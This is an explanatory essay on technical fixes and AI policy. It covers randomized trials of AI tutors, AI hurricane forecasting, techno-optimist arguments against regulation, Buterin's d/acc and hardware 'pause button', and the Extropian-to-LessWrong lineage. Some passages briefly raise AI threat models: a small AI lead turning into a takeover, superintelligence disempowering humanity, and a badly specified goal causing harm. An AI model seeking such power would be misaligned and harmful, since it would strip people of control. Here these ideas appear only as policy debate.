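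The laptops worked well as machines, but a child who cannot divide fractions needs somebody to explain the method, set exercises and correct mistakes. Teachers still had to do all of that, and they had little idea how to use the laptops. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, a brief for the Cato Institute, recommends looking for ways to build technology into everyday teaching, possibly with the help of AI.

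### Three trials of AI tutors

An AI tutor can explain, set exercises and correct mistakes, so it comes much closer than a laptop to acting on the cause of the problem. Sarewitz and Nelson had nothing comparable to consider in 2008, but the technique now seems reliable, at least for adults who actually use it. *StudentBench* (2026) invited students from all majors, measured their progress on material from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found that AI tutors and human tutors produced equivalent gains.

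Three randomized trials reported in 2026 tested such tutors in ordinary schools and universities, with very different results. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026) describes a trial that Google and the education organisation Fab AI ran in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial in Tennessee of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning charity Khan Academy. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a tutor that the University of Maryland built for its own courses.

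All three report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of the class to above about 60 percent of it.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in 12 junior secondary schools | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Length | Eight weeks of lessons | Two school years | One semester |
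| Teachers' part | Planned and led every AI lesson | Supervised practice sessions | Made the tutor available |
| Take-up | 69% reached the 12 hours requested | 96% tried it, but most seldom used it | About 15% ever used it |
| Measure | Independent maths test | District maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course |

In Sierra Leone, pupils used the tutor as part of the lesson. The teacher introduced the topic and wrote opening prompts, and pupils then worked in pairs with Gemini, Google's AI model. One typed while the other took notes and helped think through the questions. Afterwards the teacher led a discussion and summed up. Each school also had a field monitor who charged the tablets and handled technical problems.

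Google has an interest in the result, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from Gemini. Teachers in the comparison classes had attended the same day of training but then taught as usual, so their pupils went without the planned pair work and the tablets as well as the AI.

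In the Tennessee study, pupils practised on Khan Academy in remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes and could ask its tutor, Khanmigo, for help at any time with one click. The median pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and asked for help in only 17 percent of the sessions that included a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but pupils used it no more than before.

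Oreopoulos and Low found that pupils using Khan Academy with an AI tutor gained about as much as earlier research would predict without the AI. Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, emphasizes the larger gain of 0.14 standard deviations among pupils who took part for a full year (*What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*). That figure covers the whole programme, including ordinary practice, so it cannot be credited to the AI tutor. Khan had already told Chalkbeat that the tutor was a "non-event" for most students.

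The Maryland result looks much worse, but it is harder to believe. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), the education researcher Brendan Bartanen points out that only about 15 percent of the students with access opened the tutor, and about 40 percent of those opened it only once. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD on average, though this estimate was statistically uncertain. If the tutor harmed only the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by an average of nearly 2 SD, enough to send an average student almost to the bottom of the class. The same calculation for participation in online coursework, which fell by 0.90 SD, gives an absurd loss of about 6 SD.

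Something other than use of the tutor must therefore explain most of the drop. Instructors who introduced an official AI tool may have taught differently, or their students may have felt freer to use other chatbots. With only 30 instructors, and final grades as the measure, chance differences in how strictly instructors graded could also explain some of the drop. The trial is good evidence that giving students access did not help them, but only weak evidence that AI tutoring does harm. Very little tutoring took place. Only two instructors had the software set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term, and Liu and colleagues classified about 74 percent of requests as asking for information, explanations or solutions.

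The Maryland tutor ran on GPT-4o, a model far behind those available in late 2026, but a better model cannot teach students who never open it. Having an adult present does not always get students to use a tutor either. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials in which children at American elementary schools had time set aside for an AI reading tutor. Nearly half of the children left to use it alone never did, and having an adult sit with children raised use by only one to four minutes a week.

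A larger university trial had a better result. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors build AI tools for their own classes. Some built AI coaches that answered questions with further questions, and others had students interview simulated managers or customers. Scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 SD when classes were weighted equally and by 0.32 SD when students were weighted equally.

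Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own students. They may be right, but they compared these tools only with no new AI, not with a standard tutor. Maryland's instructors could also choose the course materials and the tutor's mode, and most left the mode unchanged. The help Li and colleagues gave their instructors may have mattered as much as the freedom.

Across these trials, the tutor helped most where a teacher had made it part of the course. A tutor requires months of effort from a student, far more than the few seconds of cooperation a vaccine requires from a patient. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who calls himself a "recovering technoholic", told strategy+business (2015) that the more technology people have, the more human skill they need.

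### Where will the hurricane go?

Hurricane forecasting fits the three rules almost as well as vaccination does. When a forecaster predicts where the centre of a storm will be in 72 hours, anybody can later measure how far off the prediction was, and nobody wants that error to be larger. The National Hurricane Center, the American agency that issues the official forecasts, publishes a report on its own errors every year.

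Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also had an established technique to improve when it built its hurricane forecasting model. Michigan Public (2025) reported that its engineers worked closely with government forecasters, and that the model finds patterns in historical records instead of calculating the physics. Google DeepMind (2026) says its three-day forecasts are now as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones, a gain it considers equal to about a decade of normal progress. By September, the model had predicted the paths of the year's Atlantic and Pacific storms better than the official forecasts, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

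Clear measurement is just as useful when a model fails. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts also has an AI model, which predicted storm paths better than its conventional model did in 2025. But according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), it showed "no skill whatsoever" at predicting their strength. Forecasters could see this in the error figures, so they knew not to trust it for storm strength. The National Weather Service says the hurricane center and its partners tested AI tools thoroughly before using them for operational decisions. Schools, by contrast, often buy software years before anyone runs a trial.

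A hurricane forecast solves only part of the problem. An extra day's warning helps people who have a car and somewhere to go. Governments still have to decide who pays for evacuation buses and whether people may rebuild on the same beach. Hurricane models are such a clear success partly because the people who build them don't have to settle these questions.

### The case for technical fixes

Defenders of technical fixes can point to problems that persuasion had failed to solve for generations. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. Vaccinators eradicated it by 1980, in both dictatorships and democracies, without first having to reform governments or health services. Modern contraception let couples have the smaller families that many already wanted, more effectively than lectures about overpopulation did.

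Climate change may be the best example, because the political remedy is so unpopular. In negotiations over emissions, each government tries to make the others bear the cost. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out the argument that cheap clean technology avoids this fight, because every country will want it and there will be "no burden to be shared". The cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90 percent in the 2010s. Households and businesses in Pakistan have since bought solar panels in huge numbers without anyone having to convince them about the climate, mostly because power from the grid was expensive and unreliable.

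Some environmentalists go further and say that changes in behaviour could never be enough. The Ecomodernist Manifesto, a 2015 statement by environmentalists who favour modern technology, calls cutting emissions "fundamentally a technological challenge" (quoted in Pollock, *Techno solutionism*). Its signatories argued that even dramatic limits on what each person consumes would fall well short.

All of these successes needed politics. The US government paid for research, trials and factories for Covid vaccines and guaranteed to buy the doses, which Sarewitz called "bald-faced industrial policy". German subsidies created much of the early market for solar panels, and Chinese state support helped to build the factories. But these governments needed far less agreement than a campaign to change everyone's habits would have required. That is a good reason to accept Weinberg's argument for technical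 fixes, but it doesn't show that entrepreneurs can supply them without the state.

### What can a fix hide?

The critics' best argument is that a fix can settle a dispute about aims without anyone noticing. In the Sierra Leone trial, for example, pupils who were already good at maths gained most. The benefit grew by about 0.2 standard deviations (SD) for each SD of initial skill, so pupils one SD below average gained roughly 0.06 SD and those one SD above gained roughly 0.45 SD.

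Every pupil in that example learned something, but the gap between strong and weak pupils widened. A minister who wants more engineers would call this a success, while one who wants every child to leave school able to do basic arithmetic might prefer a programme with a lower average gain. Both ministers can accept the test scores and still disagree about which aim to choose. Google's researchers say they want to help pupils who start behind, but doubt that better AI alone will do this. Woodhouse and Sarewitz (2007), in *Science policies for reducing societal inequities*, asked whether new technology in an unequal society tends to benefit the affluent most, and found enough examples to take the idea seriously.

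Critics also argue that a technical fix can reduce the pressure for reform. The Tennessee programme costs about $15 per pupil a year. Intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars, but raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. A school board could buy the software, announce that every child now has a tutor, and stop looking for money to hire people. Pakistan's solar boom carries a similar risk. When customers who can afford panels buy less power from the grid, other customers have to cover more of the grid's fixed costs, and the people with the most influence no longer suffer from its failures. Hirschman made the same point about members who leave a declining institution.

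This argument holds only if continued suffering would bring reform, and often it would not. Sierra Leone made schooling free in 2018 and still has too few qualified teachers, especially in the countryside. Withholding a useful tool from its pupils in the hope of shaming the government into hiring more teachers would be cruel and would probably fail. To support their charge, critics need to show that a better reform was achievable and that the fix displaced it, for instance because a district cut its human tutors after buying the software. The researchers in these trials set out to measure learning, so their results offer little evidence about such displacement.

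Neither general faith in technical fixes nor general suspicion of them predicts which ones work. Ten years of laptops did not help Peruvian children, but smallpox vaccine and Google's hurricane model worked. Sarewitz and Nelson's rules are a better guide because they focus on what has to happen after the device arrives. Even so, they would have given little reason to expect a gain of 0.26 standard deviations in eight weeks in Sierra Leone, where so much depended on teachers. Google's researchers explain that result by saying that what they tested "is not a technological fix", because the teachers' work mattered as much as the AI.

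## What do techno-optimists argue about AI risk and regulation?

The investor Marc Andreessen argues for techno-optimism, the view that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that people should speed it up. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that there is "no material problem" that more technology cannot solve. Sarewitz and Nelson's rules, by contrast, assume that some social problems suit a technical fix and others don't.

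Andreessen argues that economies can grow only through more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because birth rates are falling and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth. He thinks markets spread the gains widely, and cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep about 2 percent of the value they create. He regards AI as a "universal problem solver", so he wants companies to develop it as fast as they can.

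The manifesto also revives the frontier idea. Andreessen accepts that the physical frontier on Earth has closed, but writes that "the technological frontier is wide open". His list of "patron saints" includes Frederick Jackson Turner, Hayek, Stewart Brand, and Kevin Kelly and Louis Rossetto of *Wired*. He evidently places himself in the tradition that Barbrook and Cameron criticised.

Andreessen denies that techno-optimism is a political philosophy. Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The text supports Meyer's claim that the manifesto is political, since Andreessen names statism, central planning and socialism as enemies. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, calls the manifesto cyberlibertarian, which fits Winner's use of the word. The paper is less convincing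 when it attributes a shared programme to cyberlibertarians and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. Many longtermists worry about human extinction, but Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology.

Andreessen does not want a minimal state either. In the manifesto, he sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system for vulnerable people. A few months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) urged the government to work with companies to make American and Western AI dominant over China's.

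### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible and opposes most regulation of it. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* says that Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter in May 2022. Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer who now runs the computing company Extropic. In a 2023 conversation transcribed by diyhpl.us, Verdon recalled that the founders had bonded by mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research.

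In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos argues from physics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture energy and use it up, and that this tendency produced life, then intelligence, then companies and states. He treats capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whoever uses them best. He also cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. He concludes from this that society should let many experiments compete, and that regulators slow progress by making everyone behave alike.

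However, the fact that nature tends toward something is not a reason to promote it. One reader replied to the post with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her body would nourish the ecosystem. The case for competition can be made without the physics, but Fisher's theorem describes populations in which the less fit die out and the others carry on, so it is no reason to feel reassured about an experiment that could kill everyone.

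*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares Andreessen's manifesto with a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, and one from an institute that studies AI's present harms. It argues that all three camps present AI's path as predetermined, which leaves governments fewer options. This criticism fits Beff Jezos, who wants to follow the "will of the universe", better than Andreessen. Andreessen quotes the physicist David Deutsch on the future being open, and he fears that politicians could stop AI as he thinks they stopped nuclear power.

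### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has applied this outlook to law. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that governments should allow new technology by default and regulate it only after somebody has shown that it causes harm. He prefers remedies that apply after the harm occurs, such as lawsuits and consumer protection law. His main example is the internet, which the Clinton administration mostly left to private companies in the 1990s.

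Thierer contrasts this rule with the precautionary principle, which he takes to require developers to prove a technology safe before using it. He objects that if governments plan for the worst case, the best case never happens. Andreessen goes further and says the principle would have prevented almost all progress since the discovery of fire.

Techno-optimists attack the strictest version of the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration says only that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. That version would not rule out technologies such as fire. Marc Andreessen says people invented the principle to block civilian nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German clean-air policy in the early 1970s.

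Thierer accepts precaution when a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. People who fear AI would mostly agree about the last two conditions, but many want governments to act even if the probability is low.

### What does a delay cost?

"We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives", Andreessen wrote, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Economists have made a serious version of this argument about medicines since the 1970s, without the rhetoric of murder. The victims of a dangerous drug can be identified and can sue, but nobody knows who would have lived if officials had approved a good drug sooner. Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving a dangerous drug than delaying a good one, and may be too slow.

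Regulators can also be right to wait. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration delayed approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

Meyer asked who wants to slow down medical AI. A law could restrict the largest general-purpose models without restricting programs that detect tumours. Andreessen could reply that general-purpose models may speed up research on every disease, so limiting them would still delay cures.

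Suppose a rule delays AI's benefits by a year, a loss of B, and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by p. If the catastrophe would do harm equal to L, the rule prevents harm of p times L on average. The rule is worth having if p times L exceeds B, so its supporters have to believe that it does and its opponents that it does not.

| Size of the loss (L) | Smallest worthwhile p, one-year delay | Smallest worthwhile p, ten-year delay |
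|---|---|---|
| 10 times B | 10% | Never worthwhile |
| 100 times B | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 times B | 0.1% | 1% |

If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 times a year's benefits from AI, a rule justifies a year's delay if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. This is far below the high probability Thierer asks for. But the threshold applies to the reduction in risk, not the total risk. If AI has a 5 percent chance of causing the catastrophe and the rule lowers this to 4.95 percent, the reduction is only 0.05 percentage points, too small to justify the delay. The loss from delay may also be larger than it looks, because if AI's benefits grow for decades and then level off, starting a year late eventually loses a year of benefits at their highest level.

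Andreessen argues that the probability that AI will kill humanity is practically zero. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he calls the idea that it might decide to do so a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and is no more alive than a toaster. He also asks what evidence could ever prove the fear wrong.

But a program with a badly specified goal could cause damage without being alive or wanting anything in the human sense. And the lack of an agreed test doesn't show that p is below 0.1 percent. Andreessen's demand for evidence is still reasonable, because otherwise anyone could justify any rule by imagining a large enough disaster.

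L is larger when people cannot undo the loss, as with extinction. If a bank's software unfairly rejects loan applicants, the bank can correct the decisions and compensate the applicants, so it may make sense to wait for evidence before writing a rule.

A delay might also be hard to undo. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues this in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many early arguments about catastrophic AI risk appeared. In wolajacy's view, a pause would frighten investors, and progress would be difficult to restart once the money had gone. The writer considers never building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, worse than a moderate risk of extinction. If a pause could become permanent, people would risk losing much more than ten years of benefits.

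Lifland (2026), by contrast, wants developers to pause as soon as possible and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Both writers take the risk of extinction seriously, but they disagree about how much a slowdown would reduce it and whether progress would recover afterwards. The formula cannot settle this disagreement because nobody has measured p or L.

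### Can regulators know enough in advance?

Andreessen draws on Hayek's point that knowledge is scattered. Beff Jezos adds that officials use crude models of a chaotic system, and that information gets worse as it moves up a hierarchy. A mistake at the top then affects everybody. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen therefore prefers relying on existing law. Hacking, theft and making biological weapons are already crimes, and he says legislators can ban new misuses when they appear.

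Even the people who build a technology may not understand it. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers knew more about the device than anyone else, but they expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation.

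Hayek's argument also depends on prices, which reflect only the costs that somebody pays. If a developer can put strangers at risk without paying for it, prices give it no reason to be careful. A defender of markets can answer that courts could make developers pay for the harm they cause, and that developers and their insurers would then look for dangers early. This should work for ordinary accidents, but it works badly if the damage exceeds the company's value, and not at all if a disaster leaves nobody alive to sue.

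In 1980, the philosopher David Collingridge explained that people know too little about a new technology to control it well. But if they wait until they understand it, so many people and businesses will depend on it that changing it will be expensive. Of these two problems, techno-optimists emphasise the first and their critics the second.

Governments can reduce their ignorance by requiring developers to test their models and report the results. The knowledge argument is weak against a rule like this, because officials would collect information instead of deciding what to build. Andreessen worries that such powers grow. After watching governments and activists press social media companies to remove more and more content, he concluded that the slippery slope is "an inevitability". That is too strong, since governments sometimes remove rules, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's AI order on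 his first day back in office.

### Do rules protect incumbents?

Andreessen compares the politics of AI regulation to the politics of Prohibition. Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained from it because it closed their legal competitors. In the AI debate, he argues, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep out start-ups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He points out that the same banks are now much bigger.

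The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* reports a similar argument from Thierer, who has observed that large AI companies often write the rules that govern them because worried lawmakers who lack expertise turn to them for help. The rules can then favour large companies even if nobody planned it. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in sales would spend 0.05 percent of its sales on it, while a start-up with a budget of $10 million would spend half its budget.

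Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small developers. The testing requirements in Biden's order, for example, applied only to the makers of very powerful models. Opponents reply that start-ups often build on large companies' open models, so a rule that discourages a large company from releasing one would hurt start-ups too.

Markets can also become concentrated without help from regulators. The R Street Institute article describes how a company with more users gets more data, improves its service and attracts still more users, and reports that business customers complain about the cost of switching to another AI supplier. This is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels". If AI already favours the largest companies, avoiding bad rules will not be enough to keep the market open.

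Andreessen admits that exposing people's motives doesn't answer their arguments. In notes on a copy of the essay, the critic Alan Jacobs points out that Andreessen never examines his own motives, although he will get richer if AI succeeds. Neither man's suspicion is evidence of whether a given rule would prevent harm, just as bootleggers' profits from Prohibition weren't evidence of whether alcohol was ruining people's lives.

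### Is central control the greater danger?

Anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and published code, so Andreessen thinks stopping people from building it would require something like "a world government monitoring and controlling all computers". He would rather live with the misuse of AI, and use AI to defend against it.

Peter Thiel developed this fear in four lectures on the Antichrist, which he gave in San Francisco in September and October 2025. The lectures were off the record, but The Washington Post and The Guardian obtained recordings. Thiel argued that a future tyrant would gain power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from the New Testament. Frightened people would then accept a single world government. In earlier centuries the tyrant might have been an evil scientist, he said, but today it would be "a Luddite who wants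 to stop all science". His examples were Greta Thunberg, the climate activist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI.

Unlike Andreessen, Thiel accepts that new technology could cause a catastrophe. In a *New York Times* interview that June, he had listed nuclear war, biological weapons and AI among the possible disasters, and complained that people's usual answer was world government. He considers world government at least as dangerous. A global tyranny could also be an irreversible loss, because its subjects would have nowhere else to go.

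Countries have often limited dangerous technology without a world government. They have agreed to restrict the spread of nuclear weapons and to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Andreessen would reply that code, unlike plutonium, is not rare. But training the most powerful AI also takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to detect than code.

Chip controls would become more intrusive as hardware got cheaper. A post on Astral Codex Ten argued that regulating chips need not be dystopian. It suggested that if laptops ever became powerful enough to train dangerous AI, society would probably modify their chips to prevent it. One reader replied that this was the frightening part, because owners would lose control of their own computers.

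Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) makes an actual, not hypothetical, proposal for central control. It would turn both companies into government agencies, with product development organised like the national laboratories and Congress overseeing the work. A national agency is very different from a world government, and the proposal's defenders can say that voters have more influence over Congress than over venture capitalists. Thiel's argument also has a gap, because companies can help to centralise power too, as Palantir's work for the immigration service suggests. When the interviewer Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he might be building the Antichrist's tools, Thiel said he did not think so.

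### Vitalik Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares the fear of central control but also takes AI risk seriously. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), his reply to Andreessen's manifesto, he agreed that technology would make the future much better than the present. But he wrote that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that maximising profit would not automatically lead companies in the right direction. He called his alternative "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

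Buterin wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone new power to attack or control others. These could include better air filters, early detection of new viruses, and software mathematically proven to lack certain flaws. If such defences spread widely enough, governments would have less reason to watch everyone in case one person does something terrible.

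In remarks quoted by Unchained, he criticised both accelerationists and their opponents for plans that would give a few people "extreme and opaque power". He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, how a small lead in AI could turn into a takeover. So he does not trust a private laboratory with such power any more than he trusts a government.

By January 2025 Buterin had accepted that defence might not be enough. In *d/acc: one year later*, he repeated his concern that badly built superintelligence could bring doom or permanently disempower humanity. According to Coinlive, the essay proposed making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, and building a worldwide "soft pause" into industrial computer hardware. He suggested requiring regular approval for large chips from several international bodies. The approval would cover every machine or none, so nobody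 could switch off a rival's computers and keep their own running.

In December 2025 Vitalik Buterin rejected Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on new data centres and said that governments should prepare a "pause button" instead. The button would cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent if the danger became more acute, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI* (2025).

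Buterin's plan needs defenders to keep up with attackers, and they may not. A hospital has to protect every computer it owns because a hacker needs only one way in. The pause button also brings back some of the central control he wants to avoid, since somebody has to control it. Requiring several bodies to agree makes abuse harder, but it could also prevent them from acting in time. A supporter of d/acc can fairly answer that a limited emergency power is less dangerous than permanent surveillance or one company with unrivalled AI.

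### The argument in 2026

Andreessen's firm has kept promoting his case. On 1 January 2026 it republished a 2023 conversation, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. In July it reissued *Replay 2025*, in which Andreessen and Horowitz discuss permissionless innovation and AI policy with David Sacks, who had become Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, posted in April 2026, Buterin and Verdon debated whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. Coinlive reported that Buterin considered reaching human-level AI in eight years safer than reaching it in four, so he would accept some of the delay that Andreessen calls deadly. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, summarised Verdon's view as being that open competition spreads power faster than rules or technical designs can concentrate it. They also discussed open-source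 software and hardware, according to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. Both men are wary of a few companies owning the best AI, but only Buterin thinks competition might fail to prevent it.

By December Buterin was arguing with people who fear AI more than Verdon does. He criticised "Plan C", under which laboratories that care about safety would get ahead of less trusted developers and then push for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reported his objection that even these laboratories might come to mistrust one another. He preferred to widen access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and to divide control of other models' weights (the numbers that determine how they behave). On 5 December, EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) covered a further essay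 in which he added cryptographic checks and international oversight to these proposals.

Open-weight models make Buterin's position harder to defend if the worst fears about AI are right. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, so a mistake about the model's safety could not be undone. Keeping the weights private avoids that risk but leaves the model's owner with the kind of power Buterin fears.

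## Why do people with these roots also call for AI to be regulated?

In his Antichrist lectures, Peter Thiel named Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example of a Luddite who wants to stop science. In the 2000s, Thiel was one of the largest donors to Yudkowsky's research institute. Both belonged to a small network of people who expected technology to transform humanity and mostly distrusted governments. Some members later founded or funded AI companies, and others want governments to stop much of what those companies do.

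### From the Extropians to LessWrong

In 1988 Max More and Tom Bell, two graduate students in Los Angeles, started the magazine *Extropy*. They were transhumanists, who wanted people to use technology to escape ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. They were also libertarians, and the non-profit Globaia calls their philosophy, Extropianism, a libertarian variant of transhumanism. Their early principles included "boundless expansion", which extended the frontier idea into space, and "spontaneous order", a term they took from Hayek for order that arises without planning.

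The Extropians' mailing list, which began in 1991, attracted people who later became influential, including the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Yudkowsky, who joined as a teenager. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes an "up wing" tradition that treats technology as a way out of political and ethical disputes, because greater intelligence is supposed to solve every other problem. The Extropians fit this description well. Their libertarianism softened, however, and by the late 1990s More had replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society" in their list of principles.

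In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, named after a predicted moment when machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. At first he wanted to build superhuman AI as soon as possible, because he assumed that an intelligent enough machine would also be good. He soon decided that this was a mistake, because intelligence helps a machine reach whatever goals it has, and a very capable machine with bad goals would be worse than a stupid one.

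His answer at that stage was still a technical fix. He hoped that a small team would work out how to build a safe AI before anyone careless built a dangerous one, which would have required almost nobody else's agreement. Thiel gave the institute more than a million dollars over the years and helped pay for its conferences. The founders of DeepMind, one of the main companies trying to build superhuman AI, met Thiel through one of these conferences in 2010, and he became an early investor.

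Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum for people who wanted to reason better, and the network around it became known as the rationalist community. The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2024, MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research because it thought the research was going too slowly to prevent a disaster.

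### How libertarian are the rationalists?

Volunteers have surveyed LessWrong's readers on and off since 2009. Libertarians were the largest political group in *2022 Survey Results*, but liberals were the largest in a bigger survey the next year. In 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists separately.

| Group | Respondents | Politics |
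|---|---|---|
| LessWrong readers, 2022 | 186 | 33.9% libertarian, 27.3% liberal, 16.4% social democratic |
| LessWrong readers, 2023 | 558 | 25.2% libertarian, 32.3% liberal, 22.3% social democratic |
| Alignment researchers, 2024 | About 125 | About 55% progressive, four people conservative |
| Effective altruists, 2024 | About 250 | About 80% progressive, two people conservative |

In 2022, libertarians led liberals by only 11 people. The organiser had let respondents write in their own label that year, and suspected that this had taken votes from the other options. Write-ins cannot fully explain the lead, because libertarians would still have led by one if all ten people listed under "Other" had chosen "liberal". With so few volunteers, the result probably also depended on who happened to answer.

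Even so, a quarter to a third of respondents called themselves libertarians, though many of the readers' opinions were not especially libertarian. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 2022 respondents averaged 3.7 in favour of a basic income, which the state would normally fund through taxes, and 2.7 on taxes, slightly in favour of lowering them. Among those who named an American party, 36 chose the Democrats and one chose the Libertarians.

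Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog that grew out of the rationalist community, have not moved to the right as Thiel and Andreessen have. In the blog's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), which had 5,975 respondents, 7.4 percent viewed Donald Trump favourably. The blog's comments can be a poor guide to its readers' views. Commenters tend to demand harsh punishment for crime, but 86 percent of the survey's respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter.

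These readers are also a poor sample of AI developers. Only 18 percent of the 2022 LessWrong respondents gave AI as their profession, and the share was slightly lower in 2023. Most engineers at AI companies may never visit the forum. AE Studio's sample was closer because it included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but almost all of its respondents were recruited through LessWrong and a similar forum for effective altruists. It also covered only people who work on alignment, who are a minority of an AI company's staff.

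AE Studio measured how much people value liberty, using questions about government control and the right to personal wealth. Alignment researchers leaned slightly towards liberty and effective altruists slightly away from it. Yet more than 60 percent of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. When AE Studio used personality and moral values to predict who supported a pause, the liberty score was the most useful predictor, and higher scores presumably predicted less support. A concern for liberty may therefore make these researchers hesitate to support a pause, though most still do. The question did not specify whether governments would enforce the pause, and some supporters would probably accept a voluntary pause but reject a compulsory one.

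### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think this shared history explains much of modern AI. In a 2024 paper for the journal *First Monday*, they asked why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but other developers define it differently. Gebru and Torres found their explanation in seven movements, whose initials spell "TESCREAL":

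- **Transhumanism** and **Extropianism**, the movements that More and Bell promoted.
- **Singularitarianism**, the expectation that machines will soon surpass people and transform the world.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, a hope that people will merge with technology and spread through the universe.
- **Rationalism**, the outlook of the LessWrong community.
- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism**, the second of which grew out of the first.

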